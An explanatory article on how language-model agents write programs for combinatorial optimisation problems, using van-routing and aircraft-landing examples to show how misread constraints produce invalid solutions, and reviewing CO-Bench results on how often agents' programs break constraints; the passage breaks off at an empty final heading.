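# Constraint violations by language-model agents on combinatorial problems

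## What are combinatorial problems, and how do agents write programs for them?

A combinatorial problem is the task of choosing the best arrangement from a finite but very large set. Examples include planning delivery routes, drawing up a school timetable, packing boxes into a container and setting the order in which aircraft land. For decades, experts have written a mathematical model or a program for each such problem. More recently, researchers have tried giving that work to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Soprano and colleagues, 2026) reviews 103 studies of the idea from before 2025, 82 of them from 2024.

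A formal statement of a combinatorial problem has three parts. Variables stand for the decisions. Constraints are the rules that every acceptable solution must satisfy. The objective is the quantity to minimise or maximise, such as cost or distance. An instance is one case of the problem with its own numbers, and a solution to an instance gives every variable a value.

Suppose a shop has two vans, each with room for 10 parcels, and four customers to serve. Customer A has ordered 6 parcels, B 5, C 4 and D 3. All four live 10 km from the shop. A and B live 2 km apart, as do C and D. The roads from A to C and from B to D are each 5 km long, and those from A to D and from B to C are each 7 km. Each van makes at most one round trip. These numbers make up the instance. The variables are the customers each van visits and the order of its stops, and the objective is to minimize the total distance.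 The two constraints are that every customer gets their whole order from exactly one van and that no van carries more than 10 parcels.

A solution that satisfies every constraint is feasible, or valid. One violation makes it infeasible. Researchers often put the rules and the goal into a single expression. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CO-Bench*, a test of agents on 36 combinatorial problems, write the task for one instance as

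minimise f(x) + g(x) over all candidate solutions x

where f(x) is the objective and g(x) is 0 if x is feasible and infinite otherwise. Any plan that puts three or more customers in one van overloads it, so for the shop only three plans deserve a look:

| Van 1 / van 2 | Parcels | f | g | f + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B / C, D | 11 and 7 | 44 km | infinite | infinite |
| A, C / B, D | 10 and 8 | 50 km | 0 | 50 km |
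| A, D / B, C | 9 and 9 | 54 km | 0 | 54 km |

The shortest of the three plans breaks a rule. It is 6 km shorter than the best feasible plan, but no finite improvement in f can offset an infinite g. The penalty is also the same for one parcel too many as for fifty. A real driver might put the eleventh parcel on the passenger seat. If the shop would accept that with a finite penalty, the penalty belongs in f, and the rule is no longer a constraint in this sense.

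Among feasible solutions, the usual measure of quality is the optimality gap, which Da Ros and colleagues give as

gap = 100 × (Z − Z_best) / Z_best

where Z is the objective value of the solution and Z_best is the best value known, which stands in for the true optimum where nobody has proved one. The 54 km plan has a gap of 8 per cent. Putting the 44 km plan into the same formula gives −12 per cent, which looks like a record and means nothing. The gap is only worth reading after something has checked the constraints.

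A person can go through every plan for four customers, but 20 customers can be visited in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, even with a single van. Route planning of this kind is NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that solves every instance in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the instance's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Checking a proposed plan is easy by comparison, because it takes little more than adding up each van's load and making sure every customer is visited.

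Solvers such as Gurobi and OR-Tools are general-purpose programs that search for solutions to a formally stated problem. Given enough time, an exact solver can prove that its solution is the best possible, but on a large instance this may take too long to be practical. Many users need only a good feasible solution in reasonable time. Heuristics seek such solutions quickly, without proving them optimal. Some heuristics build a solution one choice at a time, while others start from a complete solution and repeatedly change it.

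One simple heuristic fills a van by going to the nearest remaining customer whose order still fits. If the first van starts with A, it skips B, because 6 + 5 is too many, and goes on to C. The second van takes B and D, which gives the best plan, at 50 km. If the first van starts with D, it goes on to C and then has no room for A or B. The second van can take only one of those two, so the other gets no parcels, which breaks a constraint even though both vans stayed within capacity at every step.

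### Three uses of a language model

The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to use a language model for optimisation. The model can answer directly (direct optimisation), translate the problem for a solver (tool-augmented), or write a program that solves it (tool-creating).

In direct answering, the language model gives the solution as text, without writing code or calling a solver. For example, it reads the four orders and the distances and replies that one van takes A and C and the other takes B and D. Peran and colleagues put the limit of this approach at about 20 variables. That figure matches experiments with GPT-4 and PaLM 2, both from 2023, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

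Translation leaves the search to a solver. The language model turns the description into variables, constraints and an objective in a form that the solver accepts. For the shop it might define y(i, k) as 1 if van k serves customer i and 0 otherwise, and then write the capacity rule as

6·y(A, k) + 5·y(B, k) + 4·y(C, k) + 3·y(D, k) ≤ 10 for each van k.

The solver now rules out any plan that puts A and B together. But it guarantees only that a plan meets the constraints in the formal model. If the language model leaves out this line, the solver sends a single van to all four customers, a round trip of 29 km with 18 parcels on board, and reports that plan as optimal. Peran and colleagues call such cases silent failures, because the code runs without errors but solves the wrong problem. They cite a test on problems with several interacting constraints, in which the solver reported a feasible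 solution for 91.1 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's formal models, but only 0.5 per cent of the formal models were correct.

Several systems run the solver code and have the language model use the result to repair its work. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) mentions two, OptiMUS and MIRROR, that revise the mathematics as well as the code. Error messages alone help with only some failures, since pure coding errors account for just 21 to 31 per cent of them, according to Peran and colleagues.

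In the remaining use, the language model writes a complete heuristic program that reads any instance of the problem and outputs a solution. The program may take many calls to the language model to write, but it runs without any. Unless it calls a solver, its own code must enforce every constraint.

In earlier systems, the language model wrote less of the program. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, searches for a short function that ranks the options inside a human-written algorithm, and the human-written part can enforce the rules. *HeuriGym* (2025), which tests agents on nine problems from engineering, biology and logistics, provides only a function name, an input path and an output path. The agent writes all the code, typically more than 300 lines per problem.

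All three uses are common. In the review by Da Ros and colleagues, the language model produced solutions directly in 28 studies, created formal models in 25, and wrote code for a solver or a heuristic in 36. These uses overlap in practice. Sun and colleagues found that 9 of the 36 final programs from one agent, which was free to write any kind of program, imported existing solver software.

### The agent loop

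A language model that writes a program in a single attempt often produces code that does not run or that finds poor solutions. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it writes a program, receives the result of running it, and revises the program. Each revision can draw on earlier programs and their results.

CO-Bench and *HeuriGym* both work this way, and both divide the instances of each problem into two groups. The development set holds the instances that the agent gets feedback on. The test set holds unseen instances, and these alone decide the agent's score. The split exists because a program can do well on a handful of familiar cases and fail on the next one. A checker, a program that tests a proposed solution against every constraint, is at work in both groups. The people who built the benchmark wrote it, and the agent never sees its code. What the agent does see changes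 from step to step:

1. The agent receives the problem description. This text sets out the objective, the constraints and the format of the input and output, and an empty function for the agent to fill in comes with it. *HeuriGym* adds the working conditions, by default eight processor cores and a limit of 10 seconds. At this point the agent has no contact with the checker at all, and the description is its only source for the rules.
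2. The agent writes a program. It can build in checks of its own, but it has to derive them from the same description, so a misreading would go into the program and the check alike.
3. An evaluation system outside the agent runs the program on the development set and applies the checker to each solution. In *HeuriGym* this means five small instances per problem, and a separate piece of code works out the cost.
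4. Feedback goes back to the agent, which now learns the checker's verdict without seeing how the checker reached it. Sun and colleagues return an evaluation score, and an infeasible solution scores 0. *HeuriGym* returns the input of each instance together with the result of the run, including diagnostic messages when the checker rejects a solution.
5. The agent revises the program, and steps 3 and 4 repeat. In *HeuriGym* the instructions depend on the verdict: as long as any instance fails, they tell the agent to find and fix the fault, and once all pass they ask only for better solutions. Sun and colleagues allow 64 steps, while *HeuriGym* reports results after one, five and ten.
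6. The final program runs on the test set. Sun and colleagues take whichever of the 64 candidates did best on the development set and give it 10 seconds per instance on one processor. The checker rules once more, but the agent can no longer act on the ruling.

The last step evaluates a program on many instances, so the quantity to minimise becomes the average of f + g. That average is infinite if the program breaks even one constraint on one instance. Sun and colleagues use a milder penalty in their main score. A solution that matches the best known one scores 1, while an infeasible solution scores 0 and doesn't affect the program's scores on other instances.

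A program that gets good feedback in steps 3 to 5 can still do badly in step 6. The development set can reveal a missing constraint only if that constraint matters in at least one of its instances. Suppose each of the shop's vans holds 20 parcels, and no development instance has more than 20 parcels to deliver. A program with no capacity check would pass them all, and the first overloaded van would appear in the test. *HeuriGym* reduces this risk by choosing development instances in which different constraints matter. However, its test instances are at least ten times larger, so a program that handles the small ones may run out of time.

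In some loops, the agent doesn't see even the checker's verdict. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write programs for 100 combinatorial problems, with up to four rounds of revision. The feedback covered whether the program ran, whether its output had the right format and values in the permitted range, and whether it finished a harder instance in time. It did not cover the problem's own constraints, which the checker tested only after the revisions ended. A program that overloaded a van on every instance could go through all four rounds without the feedback reporting the error, whereas the loops of CO-Bench and *HeuriGym* would have reported it after the first run.

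## How does one misread rule make a schedule invalid?

The capacity rule for the vans is hard to get wrong, because a program only has to add up the parcels in each van. The aircraft landing problem has a rule that looks almost as simple but is easy to weaken by accident. A program with the weaker rule can return valid schedules for many instances before it returns an invalid one.

### The aircraft landing problem

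Beasley, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2000), in *Scheduling aircraft landings*, set out the standard version of the aircraft landing problem. An airport knows in advance which planes are coming and chooses a landing time for each. Every plane has a time window, from its earliest to its latest allowed landing time, and a target time inside that window. A plane that misses its target incurs a penalty for each minute, at one rate for landing early and another for landing late. A separation requirement also sets the minimum time between two landings, which depends on the two planes and their order. A light plane landing after a heavy one needs a longer gap than a heavy plane landing after a light one, because a heavy plane leaves turbulent air behind it.

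For a single runway, let x_i be the landing time of plane i, and let E_i, T_i and L_i be its earliest, target and latest times. Its penalties per minute are g_i for landing early and h_i for landing late. S_ij is the separation that applies if i lands before j. The task is then to

minimise the sum over all planes of g_i · max(0, T_i − x_i) + h_i · max(0, x_i − T_i)

subject to

E_i ≤ x_i ≤ L_i for every plane i

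x_j − x_i ≥ S_ij for every pair of planes in which i lands before j.

The last line covers every pair, including planes with others landing between them. It also hides a choice, since nobody knows at the outset which plane of a pair will land first. Beasley and colleagues used a mixed-integer zero-one model, which combines ordinary numbers with variables that can only be 0 or 1. In a model of this kind, d_ij can be 1 if i lands before j and 0 if it lands after, and the separation rule becomes

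x_j ≥ x_i + S_ij − M · (1 − d_ij)

where M is a number so large that the rule has no effect when d_ij is 0. A tutorial for Choco-solver, an open-source solver, expresses the choice more directly for ten planes: for any two of them, either the first lands early enough before the second or the second lands early enough before the first. Ten planes make 45 pairs. Early studies went up to 50 planes, according to *Aircraft Landing Problem* (2013), and 50 planes make 1,225 pairs.

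The penalties correspond to f from the previous section, and the separations to g. *Airplane landing problem*, a worked example for another solver, toulbar2, treats them the same way. It assigns a "soft" cost for how far each plane lands from its target time and a "hard" cost for each pair that lands too close together. It gives 700 as the lowest possible penalty for airland1, a small instance.

That instance comes from OR-Library, an archive of test data that researchers have been expanding for over 30 years. Sun and colleagues took most of CO-Bench's problems from it, including this one. Hexaly's *Aircraft landing* (2021), a tutorial from a solver company, describes the file format. Each file starts with the number of planes and a "freeze time", then lists each plane's appearance time, its earliest, target and latest landing times, its two penalty rates and its separations from the other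 planes. The toulbar2 program skips the freeze and appearance times, which matter only when new planes appear during planning. Agents in CO-Bench don't have to work out the format, because a loading function reads the files for them.

Haji, Delarosa Quiros and Najafirad (2026), in *Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis*, reproduce CO-Bench's problem text and spell out the checker's rules. The text asks for schedules that meet "all pairwise separation requirements". The program has to return a landing time and a runway number for each plane. The checker then makes three tests:

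- Every plane lands within its window.
- Every runway number is a whole number between 1 and the number of runways.
- For any two planes on the same runway, if plane i lands no later than plane j, the gap between them is at least separation[i][j].

### An example with three planes

The following example is constructed, not taken from OR-Library. Three planes share one runway, all times are in minutes, and each minute off target adds a penalty of 1.

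| Plane | Window | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0–10 | 0 |
| B | 0–10 | 3 |
| C | 0–7 | 6 |

The separation is 3 minutes for every pair in either order, except that C must land at least 8 minutes after A if A lands first. Each row of the separation matrix stands for the plane that lands first.

| First plane | Then A | Then B | Then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 8 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – |

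Landing planes A, B and C at their target times of 0, 3 and 6 minutes incurs no penalty, but the schedule is invalid because A and C land 6 minutes apart and need 8. Checking only consecutive landings would miss this violation, because B lands 3 minutes after A and C lands 3 minutes after B, which is enough separation for both pairs.

Adjusting the landing times slightly doesn't help, because A can't land before minute 0 and C can't land after minute 7. If A goes first, the gap between them is at most 7 minutes, so C has to land before A.

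The best valid schedule has B landing at 3, C at 6 and A at 9, for a total penalty of 9. A must land at least 3 minutes after C, so if C lands on target at 6, A lands at 9 or later and has a penalty of at least 9. Landing C a minute earlier can make A one minute less late, but it also makes C one minute early, so the total stays at 9. Landing C after its target makes both of them later. A and C therefore have a combined penalty of at least 9 in any valid schedule, and in this one B adds nothing because it lands on target.

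The invalid schedule looks 9 points better than the best valid one. It also has the planes in the wrong order, so a program can't repair it by adjusting the landing times and has to choose a different order.

### Checking neighbours or checking pairs

A program that accepts 0, 3 and 6 might contain a check like this one:

```
sort the planes on the runway by landing time
for each plane i except the last:
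    j = the next plane after i
    if t[j] - t[i] < S[i][j]:
        reject
accept
```

Here t[i] is the landing time of plane i and S is the separation matrix. The code uses the right matrix in the right direction, and would insist on 8 minutes if C came directly after A. Once B lands between them, though, it never compares A with C. The correct check goes through all the pairs:

```
for each plane i on the runway:
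    for each other plane j on the runway:
        if t[i] <= t[j] and t[j] - t[i] < S[i][j]:
            reject
accept
```

Checking only neighbouring planes is an easy mistake to make, partly because descriptions of the problem differ by a word or two. Beasley and colleagues require separation between a plane and "all successive planes", meaning every plane that lands later. The Hexaly tutorial and another version of it, Hexaly's *Aircraft Landing Problem*, require separation "between two successive planes", which most readers would take to mean neighbours. That phrase comes from the tutorials' introductions, and the solver models could still check every pair. CO-Bench's description is not ambiguous on this point, so its wording doesn't explain why an agent would check only neighbours there.

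The neighbour check is also attractive because it is faster. For 50 planes it makes 49 comparisons, while the correct check, as written, looks at 2,450 ordered pairs. This difference matters because a heuristic may run its check on a very large number of candidate schedules within 10 seconds. The heuristic can safely skip most of the comparisons by working back from each plane only until the gap reaches the largest separation in the matrix, because any earlier plane is then far enough away. In the example the largest separation is 8, so the program would still compare C with A.

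### When the neighbour check is enough

For many instances the neighbour check is perfectly sound. It works whenever the separations satisfy the triangle inequality, which for any three planes i, j and k requires

S_ik ≤ S_ij + S_jk.

In words, the separation between two planes is never longer than the two separations that apply when a third plane lands between them.

The proof builds up from neighbours. Number the planes on a runway in landing order, and suppose that every plane keeps the required distance from the one directly before it. The claim is that it then keeps the required distance from all the earlier ones too. For planes one place apart, that is the assumption. Now suppose the claim holds for planes up to m places apart. Take planes i and k that are m + 1 places apart, and let j be the plane directly before k. Then

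x_k − x_i = (x_j − x_i) + (x_k − x_j) ≥ S_ij + S_jk ≥ S_ik.

The first inequality holds because i and j are m places apart and j and k are neighbours. The second is the triangle inequality. The claim therefore holds for m + 1 places and, by induction, for any distance.

The neighbour check can accept an invalid schedule if the triangle inequality fails for some planes i, j and k. If i lands at time 0, j at S_ij and k at S_ij + S_jk, both neighbouring gaps are exactly long enough, but i and k are too close. The neighbour check accepts these times, although the windows may rule them out. In the three-plane example, the inequality fails because 8 is more than 3 + 3.

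One quick test is whether the largest separation is at most twice the smallest. If it is, the triangle inequality must hold, because any two separations add up to at least twice the smallest. The OR-Library format does not guarantee the inequality, because each ordered pair of planes has its own separation.

### Why the development set can miss it

Suppose a development instance has the same three planes, but C needs to land only 6 minutes after A. The triangle inequality now holds, since 6 = 3 + 3, so the neighbour check and the full check accept exactly the same schedules. Landing at 0, 3 and 6 is valid and incurs no penalty. If every development instance is like this, the bug stays hidden until a test instance requires 8 minutes between A and C instead of 6. The missing capacity check in the van example stays hidden in the same way.

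Keeping the candidate with the highest development score, as CO-Bench does, doesn't remove the bug either. On instances that satisfy the triangle inequality, a program with the neighbour check scores at least as well as an otherwise identical program with the full check. It may score better, because it can try more schedules in the same time.

Even when a matrix breaks the inequality, the error shows up only if the program schedules the three planes in the bad order and close together. If C's target were 8 and its window ran to 10, landing at 0, 3 and 8 would be valid and incur no penalty, so the missing comparison would do no harm. The program could therefore pass a development set that contains such matrices.

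Choosing harder development instances isn't a sure remedy. Haji and colleagues measure the difficulty of an aircraft landing instance as

(planes / runways) × (90th percentile of the separations / average window width).

The difficulty measure rises when runways are crowded and windows are tight. A ten-plane instance has 90 separations, and one unusually long separation may not change their 90th percentile. An instance can therefore be rated easy even though it exposes the bug. If all the separations are equal, the instance won't expose the bug, however crowded it is.

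In the tests by Haji and colleagues, the final programs of several agents produced valid schedules for 96.55 per cent of the aircraft landing instances, which fits 28 out of 29. Either a neighbour check or a program running out of time on one large instance could cause a single failure like that, and the percentage isn't enough to tell which it was.

Those programs could also replace a valid schedule with an invalid one. Each program is supposed to submit a series of schedules, each better than the one before, and only the last one before the time limit counts. A program with the neighbour check might start with the valid schedule B, C, A at a cost of 9. If it then finds A, B, C at a cost of 0, it will submit that as an improvement, and the checker will reject it.

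### Two other slips

A program can check every pair correctly and still fail when it tries to repair a schedule. Suppose it assigns landing times in the order A, B, C with this rule:

```
for each plane j in the chosen order:
    t[j] = the larger of target[j] and
           the latest t[i] + S[i][j] over all planes i already placed
```

A lands at 0 and B at 3. C then has to wait until 8 to keep its separation from A. All the separations are now correct, but C's window closed at 7. The program needs one more line that rejects the order if t[j] is later than the end of j's window. Cutting the time back to the end of the window instead would put C at 7 and bring back the separation error, now by 1 minute instead of 2.

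The other mistake is to read the separation matrix in the wrong direction. S[A][C] is the gap required when A lands first, but a program may look up S[C][A] instead. It then allows C to land 3 minutes after A, and requires A to wait 8 minutes after C. It accepts the schedule 0, 3 and 6 even if it compares every pair, and it rejects the best valid schedule, in which A lands 3 minutes after C. The neighbour check can accept invalid schedules, but it never rejects a valid one. If the matrix is symmetric, with the same separation in both orders, reading it backwards makes no difference, so a development set of symmetric instances would not reveal the mistake.

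The table gives the schedule that each error produces in the example, and what a checker with detailed messages could report.

| Error in the program | A, B, C land at | Cost | Checker's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares neighbours only | 0, 3, 6 | 0 | A and C are 6 apart and need 8 |
| Reads the matrix backwards | 0, 3, 6 | 0 | A and C are 6 apart and need 8 |
| Delays C without rechecking its window | 0, 3, 8 | 2 | C lands at 8 and its window ends at 7 |
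| Delays C, then cuts back to its window | 0, 3, 7 | 1 | A and C are 7 apart and need 8 |
| None | 9, 3, 6 | 9 | Valid |

All four faulty programs appear to have a lower cost than the correct one. The first two produce the same schedule and the same message, although they need different corrections. Removing B from the instance would distinguish them, because A and C would then be neighbours. The first program would apply the 8-minute rule correctly, while the second would still land them at 0 and 6. In the third case, the message concerns a window, and the programmer has to trace it back to a step meant to fix a separation.

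Some misreadings instead make a program stricter than the rules require. CO-Bench states that the separation "may differ" for planes on different runways, but the instance includes only a matrix for planes on the same runway, and the checker tests only those pairs. Suppose the airport in the example opens a second runway. C can land there at 6, with A at 0 and B at 3 on the first, and the total penalty falls to 0. A program that applied the matrix across both runways would return a valid schedule with a penalty of 9. Sun and colleagues score a schedule by taking its penalty and the best known penalty and dividing the smaller by the larger. This valid schedule would therefore score 0 divided by 9, or 0, the same as an invalid one.

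## How often do agents' programs break the constraints?

A program with the neighbour check can fail on one instance and return valid schedules for all the rest. Failure figures differ widely depending on whether that counts as one bad instance or one bad program, and CO-Bench reports both. Its results are from early in the period. Sun and colleagues released a preprint in April 2025 and a revised version at the AAAI conference in 2026, and the models they tested came out in 2024 and early 2025.

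### How CO-Bench counts

The 36 problems have 6,482 test instances, an average of about 180 per problem, and the largest instance has 11,000 variables. The problems cover packing (nine), scheduling (seven), graphs and sets (five), cutting (four), facility location (four), routing (three), assignment (two) and tree construction (two).

Some problems have far more constraints than others. In the travelling salesman problem, a tour only has to visit every city exactly once and return to its start. According to the project page of Sun and colleagues, crew scheduling forbids overlapping tasks, allows only certain transitions from one task to the next, limits each crew's duty time and caps the number of crews. One of the container problems limits how much weight a box can bear, in addition to the usual constraints on space, overlap and orientation.

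The main measure is the average score. Sun and colleagues score each feasible solution as in the aircraft landing example, dividing the smaller of its objective value and the best known value by the larger. The 54 km delivery plan from the van example would score 50/54, or 0.93. An infeasible solution scores 0, as does a program that crashes or exceeds the 10-second limit. They average the scores within each problem and then over the 36 problems, so a problem with ten instances counts as much as one with several hundred.

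The valid-solution rate is much stricter. It is the share of problems for which the program returned a feasible solution to every test instance, without an error or a timeout. By this rule, the aircraft landing programs that produced valid schedules for 28 of 29 instances would count the same as a program that failed on all 29.

The rule is hard to satisfy with this many instances. If a program has a 1 per cent chance of failing on each instance, independently of the others, its chance of getting through 180 instances without a failure is 0.99^180, or about 16 per cent. Real failures tend to cluster on large instances or on one unusual feature of the data, so they are not independent, but the example shows how a program that rarely fails can still count as invalid.

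### High scores on fewer valid problems

Sun and colleagues compared nine "agentic frameworks", which are ways of organising a language model's work. In one, the model wrote a program once, with no loop. The other eight had 64 steps each and used o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025.

Best-of-N writes many separate programs and keeps the one with the highest development score. Greedy Refinement keeps revising the best program so far. FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo are evolutionary methods that keep a population of programs and draft new ones from it. EoH also evolves written descriptions of the ideas behind the code, and ReEvo adds written reflections on earlier attempts. AIDE and MSTC-AHD arrange earlier programs in a tree and choose which branch to extend. In Chain of Experts, several agents with different roles work together on one program. Sun and colleagues adapted FunSearch, like the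 others, to write the entire program instead of one short function.

The table gives the results with o3-mini, with rates converted to numbers of problems. The last column gives the number of problems on which the agent had a higher average score than a baseline of tuned classical solvers.

| Method | Average score | Valid problems, out of 36 | Problems above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical baseline | 0.797 | 22 | – |
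| FunSearch | 0.842 | 18 | 23 |
| Greedy Refinement | 0.840 | 20 | 25 |
| EoH | 0.840 | 20 | 20 |
| ReEvo | 0.774 | 20 | 16 |
| Best-of-N | 0.774 | 17 | 15 |
| MSTC-AHD | 0.762 | 20 | 16 |
| AIDE | 0.753 | 19 | 10 |
| Chain of Experts | 0.295 | 5 | 3 |

FunSearch had the highest average score, 0.842 against the baseline's 0.797, but it produced valid solutions for only 18 of the 36 problems (a rate of 0.500), compared with 22 for the baseline (0.611). No agent produced valid solutions for more than 20 problems (0.555).

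The best agents and the baseline of tuned solvers therefore differ by only two problems. If each problem were an independent draw, chance alone would typically shift a count of 20 out of 36 by about three, so the figures don't establish that the best agents are less reliable than the tuned solvers. They do show that both failed at least once on more than a third of the problems.

The average score also limits how many instances can have failed. No solution scores more than 1 and every failure scores 0, so FunSearch's average of 0.842 means that at most 15.8 per cent of instances failed, with each problem given equal weight. Its scores on the 36 problems add up to 0.842 × 36, or 30.3. Even if its 18 valid problems all scored 1, the 18 that count as invalid would have to contribute 12.3, an average of 0.68. Its programs therefore returned feasible solutions to at least 68 per cent of instances,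 on average, in the problems that count as invalid.

By the same reasoning, the classical solvers used as the baseline may have failed on up to 20.3 per cent of instances. They may therefore have failed on more instances than FunSearch did, spread over fewer problems. The share of failed instances matters to somebody who needs one valid plan for tomorrow, while the valid-solution rate matters more to a company that wants to install a program and stop checking it.

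Greedy Refinement beat the baseline on 25 problems, but its programs were valid on every instance of only 20, so at least five of its wins came on problems where its program failed on some instance. The same is true of at least five of FunSearch's 23 wins. In these cases, a high average on the other instances made up for the failures.

The loop can also favor a program that sometimes breaks constraints, because it keeps the program with the best average development score. For example, on a development set of 20 instances, one program might be valid on all 20 and score 0.80 on each. Another might break a constraint on one instance, scoring 0 there, and score 0.90 on the other 19. The second program averages 0.855, so the loop keeps it.

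AIDE was an exception. Its average score was slightly lower than that of best-of-N, but its programs were valid on 19 problems instead of 17. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may be because AIDE can debug earlier programs.

### Programs written in a single attempt

In the setting without a loop, which Sun and colleagues call "Direct Answer", the model still writes a program rather than giving the solution itself as text, but it has one attempt and no feedback. The preprint gives the results for all 15 models.

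| Model | Average score | Valid problems, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 0.650 | 13 |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.650 | 14 |
| o1 (medium) | 0.617 | 13 |
| o1 (high) | 0.615 | 15 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 0.571 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.525 | 9 |
| Grok-3 Thinking | 0.507 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.475 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.435 | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.412 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 6 |
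| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.359 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.254 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.234 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.123 | 2 |

The words in brackets are settings for how long the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, clearly produced more valid programs than the others. At its high setting, o1 wrote valid programs for the most problems, 15, although three entries above it have higher average scores. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote valid programs for more than twice as many problems as DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 has the higher average score.

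In the preprint, o3-mini at its medium setting produced valid solutions to 13 problems in a single attempt, 17 with best-of-N and 20 with Greedy Refinement. For GPT-4o, the counts were 6, 10 and 11. Best-of-N tests many programs and picks the best without revising any, so both models could get more than half of their gain without revision. Revising the programs added three problems for o3-mini and one for GPT-4o.

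Adding agents did not help in the same way. Chain of Experts with o3-mini was valid on 5 problems, compared with 13 for a single attempt by the same model. With GPT-4o it was valid on 7, one more than the model alone.

### Violations, timeouts and crashes

All of these rates count timeouts and crashes as well as broken constraints. Sun and colleagues sorted the invalid solutions of five agents into code errors, timeouts and constraint violations. Code errors, which they define as bugs that prevent compilation, were the rarest. Constraint violations were more common than timeouts for Greedy Refinement and ReEvo, but less common for FunSearch, AIDE and best-of-N.

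This ranking limits what share of the invalid solutions could have broken a constraint. For FunSearch, the share must be less than half, because timeouts outnumbered violations. For Greedy Refinement and ReEvo, it must be more than a third, because violations were the largest of three groups. These shares can't be multiplied by the 18 or 16 invalid problems, because the analysis sorts solutions, and a single problem can have a timeout on one instance and a violation on another.

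Violations can make up a larger share of an agent's failures without becoming more numerous. If an agent has ten timeouts and six violations, and a faster version of its program removes six of the timeouts, the share of violations rises from 38 to 60 per cent. A similar effect may explain the high shares for Greedy Refinement and ReEvo, which were each valid on more problems than FunSearch, AIDE or best-of-N.

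When a program crashes or runs out of time, the user notices because there is no plan. When a program returns a plan that puts 11 parcels in a van with room for 10, the user won't notice the error until somebody counts the parcels. A valid-solution rate of 0.5 doesn't separate these two kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how many bad plans would have gone out unnoticed.

### What the agents were compared with

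Sun and colleagues call their baseline a "human expert" in the preprint and a "classical solver" in the AAAI version. In the preprint, they report writing the algorithms themselves, with up to 30 minutes for each problem and free use of search engines, AI tools and any other software. In the AAAI version, they describe spending about 30 minutes per problem choosing an existing solver and tuning its settings on the development set. For instance, they used LKH for the travelling salesman problem and Gurobi for finding the largest set of unconnected points in a graph.

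The valid-solution rate is 0.611 in both versions, and the average score changes only from 0.803 to 0.797, so the two versions seem to describe the same baseline. The later name is the safer one to use. Half an hour of an expert's time is a fair match for an agent with 64 attempts, but it is far from the best that people can do, since specialists have worked on some of these problems for decades. The agents beat the best solutions in the literature on 3 of the 36 problems.

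The preprint also tested two general solvers, with one formal model per problem. Gurobi gave valid solutions on 9 of the 36 problems (0.250) and OR-Tools on 3 (0.083). These rates seem surprisingly low, because a solver enforces every constraint in its formal model. The solvers' average scores were 0.316 and 0.301, both lower than GPT-4o's in a single attempt.

Errors in the solver models may explain some of the failures. o3-mini, at its high setting, drafted the code, and Sun and colleagues then revised it by hand for correctness and completeness, but they could have missed a constraint. The time limit is another likely cause. With 10 seconds on one processor, a solver may not find any feasible solution to a large instance, and returning no solution counts as a failure, just as breaking a constraint does. Some of the problems are also hard to express in the form that such solvers expect.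 Packing circles of different sizes into a larger circle, for example, involves distances between centres, which are not linear. The rates don't separate these causes, so they are a poor guide to what Gurobi or OR-Tools can do with a well-built model and more time. Requiring success on every instance within a short time limit is also difficult for any method.

### Newer runs on CO-Bench

The leaderboard on Sun and colleagues' project page has the same entries as the AAAI paper, so the highest valid-solution rate for an agent is still o3-mini's. That rate should not be quoted as the rate for current models.

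A more recent run, in *SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reports only scores, not how often programs broke the constraints. It tested six search systems on all 36 problems in October 2026, with three hours of searching allowed. In the paper's own system, Qwen3-30B writes most of the programs, and GPT-5, a much larger model from August 2025, occasionally supplies a new strategy. That system had the highest average score, 0.913, followed by LEVI with 0.880.

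Both scores are higher than FunSearch's 0.842, but the scales differ. Ha and colleagues drew at most 50 instances per problem and used 30 per cent of them for the test, so no problem has more than 15 test instances. They also let a solution score above 1 when it beats the best known one. Their system scored 1.33 on one of the circle-packing problems, which raises the average and can hide failures elsewhere. Even a valid-solution rate from this run would not be comparable with the old one. The imaginary program with a 1 per cent chance of failure on each instance has a 0.86 probability of completing 15 instances without a failure, compared with 0.16 for 180.

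The scores for single problems still give some information about validity. On aircraft landing, five of the six systems scored between 0.88 and 0.91, and the sixth, AdaEvolve, scored 0.983. With at most 15 test instances and three runs, one failure in one run would lower the average by at least 1/45, or 0.022. AdaEvolve's score was only 0.017 below 1, so its programs must have returned valid schedules for every instance in every run, provided that no schedule scored above 1. The other five systems scored low enough to have had a few failures, but valid schedules that were somewhat too costly would give the same scores.

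The systems tend to score low on problems with many interacting constraints. The six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.62 on container loading with weight restrictions, between 0.29 and 0.53 on crew scheduling, and between 0.45 and 0.68 on a knapsack problem with both upper and lower limits. All six scored 1.00 on plain assignment and on siting warehouses without capacity limits. These scores only suggest that programs break constraints more often when many constraints interact, because a valid but poor solution also lowers the score.

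All six systems scored exactly 0.6087 on the shortest-path problem with resource limits, which raises doubts about the benchmark itself. Six different searches are unlikely to produce identical mistakes. More likely, no program can earn credit on some instances, or some of the reference values are unreachable, perhaps because of an error in the data. If so, a perfect valid-solution rate may not be attainable in CO-Bench, and part of the gap between 20 and 36 would not be due to the agents.

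### An hour instead of ten seconds

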